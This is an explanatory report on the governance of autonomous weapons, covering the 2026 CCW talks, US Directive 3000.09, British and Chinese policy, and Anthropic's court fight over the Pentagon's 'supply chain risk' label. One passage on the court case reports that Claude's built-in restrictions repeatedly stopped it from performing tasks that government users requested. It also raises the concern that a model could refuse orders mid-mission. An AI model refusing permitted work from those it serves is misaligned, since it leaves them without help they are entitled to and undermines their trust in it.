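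The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was a large majority of the CCW's membership, if all 98 belonged to it, but it was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus. A year earlier, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had predicted that Russia, the United States or others might well veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

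The members agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) calls the agreement watered down and attributes this to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. These accounts are compatible because one open objection is enough to stop a proposal, so other governments that dislike it can avoid blame by staying silent.

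The group now has to produce an instrument by a set date, which goes further than another agreement to keep talking. However, a political declaration could fulfil the mandate, and the 98 states wanted more than that. Supporters of explainability also start from a weaker position than in July, when they only had to defend a word that the September draft later dropped. They would now have to persuade every member to restore it.

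States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Outside the CCW, no single state could have kept "explainable" out of the text. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Russia has called discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW counterproductive.

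## National rules and the limits set by AI suppliers

The agreements governments have reached in Geneva on autonomous weapons are not yet binding. An army deploying the sentry robot at its depot tomorrow would have to obey the law of armed conflict, but otherwise it would answer mostly to its own government's rules and to the terms of the companies that supplied the robot and its software. The United States has published more detailed rules than most other military powers. In 2026 its defence department also fought one of its AI suppliers in court, after the supplier refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons.

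### How the American directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It sets standards for design and testing and requires senior officials to approve some weapons, but it does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

The directive uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon and includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Lupynis drone is semi-autonomous because its pilot selects the car before letting go of the stick. The sentry is autonomous because "armed intruders" is a category and not a specific group, as in the Geneva text. It would be semi-autonomous if it fired only at people the supervisor had selected one by one.

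Designers of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive doesn't define this phrase, as Arms Control Today pointed out when the new version appeared. It also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer's decision to switch the sentry on at dusk might meet the requirement.

The testing rules are more specific and require "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive sets no maximum error rate, although it requires a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.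 Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so someone in the department has to decide how many unintended engagements, including those that kill civilians, are acceptable.

One clause of the directive addresses opacity by requiring designers to choose suitable technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy of the directive from CNAS (2023), Scharre notes that this language was new and connects it with the spread of deep neural networks after 2012. American delegates in Geneva opposed an explainability requirement similar to one in their own department's policy.

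The clause probably demands less than it seems to. It requires people to be able to explain the technology, so an engineer who could describe how the sentry's network was trained and how it performed in trials might satisfy it. The lists of points that senior officials must verify before they approve a weapon cover test results, training, legal review and an interface that operators can readily understand, but do not mention explainability. They also require consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "an appropriate understanding of the technology". An official could cite that principle to reject an unreadable controller, but could also easily approve it if satisfied with the test results.

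### Who has to approve the sentry

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before soldiers use the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The Phalanx is exempt under this rule, and so would be a neural network that did the same job. The sentry is not exempt, because it shoots at people. This distinction is sensible, because testing can prove much less about people at a fence than about objects.

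The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to apply because it depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the sentry's approval step were only a software setting, the army could say it never intended to turn it off. The Geneva text is stricter because its test is what a weapon can do.

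Retraining raises a similar difficulty, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Reviewers might see new weights as a routine update even if the weights make the sentry behave very differently in fog.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. The waiver does not cover the testing and design rules, so even a rushed weapon formally has to meet them. But the directive is the department's own internal order, so the department can rewrite it, and the farmer's family could not sue to enforce it.

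### The revision that President Trump ordered

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

Critics fear that the new version will be weaker. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks to troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but its approval does not make them law.

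The department does not always follow its existing guidance either. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, of ten officials who were building ten weapons and tools with AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the office that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

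### British and Chinese rules

Britain's main documents are a 2022 policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, the directive calls for "appropriate human oversight" and the wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the 2022 policy, this can mean real-time supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand, so Britain does not require a person to be involved at the moment of firing.

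The British policy goes further than the American directive by making understanding one of its main principles. The relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so. But the policy also accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain fully. It requires officials to be able to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for it. If nobody could interpret the sentry's network, the army could instead audit what the sentry did in trials.

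China has not published a comparable directive for its own forces. It set out its position in papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, which describe unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

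The natural reading of China's 2022 paper is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, and hardly any army would want such a weapon. Either an off switch or weights frozen after training would exclude the sentry. The feature about learning is the closest to a concern about opacity, but it covers networks that change during use, not networks that nobody can interpret. The paper also asks that acceptable weapons be reliable, stay under human control and comply with the law of armed conflict.

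| Rules | Must anyone understand the controller? | Must it perform well in tests? | What happens if the sentry falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, to an "appropriate" degree | Yes, in realistic conditions | Senior officials should refuse approval, unless the deputy secretary waives their review |
| United Kingdom | Yes, but an audit of outputs may be enough | Yes | Accountable officials should withhold approval |
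| China | No | It must be reliable, but no test is specified | No published consequence |

In all three countries the government that wants the weapon also decides whether it meets the standard.

### What Anthropic refused

A supplier can add its own limits by contract. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Claude is a general-purpose model, but according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), it could be deployed to independently identify a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met and launch a strike.

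In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

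Anthropic did not reject autonomous weapons on principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they would need did not exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

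This argument is about reliability, not whether anyone can read the model's reasoning, so it could stop applying as models improve, even if they remain just as opaque. The statement also gives no error rates and describes no tests, so readers have to take the claim largely on trust. It is plausible, though, because even a much newer Claude model often failed to give a fully correct answer in the *EmbodiSafety* tests.

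### The government's reply

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said at the time that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate the terms of its decisions. If that was sincere, the dispute was about who has authority over future uses, not about a weapon anyone had planned. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement by the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems.

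On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei had already complained that the government was threatening both to label the company a security risk and to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to security.

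In court the government relied partly on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds restrictions into the model itself, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation then under way abroad. The appeals court agreed that this left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

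This complaint about predictability is reasonable, since a commander who cannot interpret a model cannot rule out that it will refuse an order halfway through a mission. But the same is true of a model from a company that has accepted every lawful use, because the contract changes what the company may object to without changing the model's weights. To know how a model will behave in combat, the department has to test it or find a way to interpret it, whoever the supplier is.

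### Where the case stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

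The final rulings also differed. In August the San Francisco court found the designation it reviewed unlawful. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

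On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, the date of Morse's article. Unless it has acted since, the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

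### Terms that other suppliers have set

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within two days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI listed directing autonomous weapons among its red lines, but the contract wording it published permits all lawful purposes. Under that wording, the model is barred from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, this restriction may forbid very little, and it could forbid even less if the department weakens its policy.

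OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. This limit is more useful because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a policy. The sentry could still consult a model over a radio link, but not if an enemy jammed the link.

Other large companies have loosened their terms. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped that promise in February 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Reuters reported in the same month that Chinese researchers with links to the army had already built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta said it had not permitted this, but it could not take back weights that anyone could download. Freely available models are also the most likely to be used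 inside a robot, since some are small enough to run on its own computer.

Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, made a broader promise in October 2022. They pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to check what customers planned to do with them where possible. A year later, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that looked like a Unitree Go1, according to the website The War Zone. Anyone can order that model online, so its maker's pledge does little to stop a buyer from arming it. Ghost Robotics, an American rival, did not sign the pledge, and another company had displayed a rifle on a Ghost robot in 2021. Foundation, the maker of the Phantom humanoids, asks only that a human make the final decision on force.

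### Should suppliers decide?

The case against supplier limits is partly democratic. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but not a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk for the military even without intending sabotage. That is hard to dispute for a weapon already in use, since no army should depend on a controller that its maker can change or switch off during a battle.

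Suppliers can reply that they know their products' weaknesses. An engine maker can warn an air force not to fly above a certain height without taking over its strategy. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly a warning of this kind, whereas its objection to mass surveillance was chiefly a political judgement about what a democracy should do. A warning also deserves more weight when it costs the supplier money, as the one about autonomous weapons did, although Anthropic may have gained some public goodwill from it.

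But the supplier's knowledge has limits too. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where Claude fails in the company's tests, but not what the people at a particular fence look like at harvest time or how many of them carry rifles. If the model is opaque even to its developers, they may be no better than the army at predicting how it will behave there. Suppliers' expertise is therefore a good reason to take their warnings that a model is not ready seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe their assurances that it is.

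The most sensible arrangement would let a supplier refuse to sell a model for a use it considers unsafe, and require it to disclose the weaknesses it knows about. After the sale, the state should decide how to use the model and answer for the results. Anthropic's offer to keep its models available during a move to another provider was roughly in line with this.

Punishing a supplier for refusing goes further than buying elsewhere. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for turning down the Pentagon's demands. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what counts as a supply chain risk. Both organisations have an interest in making these arguments. But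 a company that has watched this dispute may well hesitate to warn the Pentagon that its controller mistakes hoes for rifles, and the officer at the depot needs that warning most.
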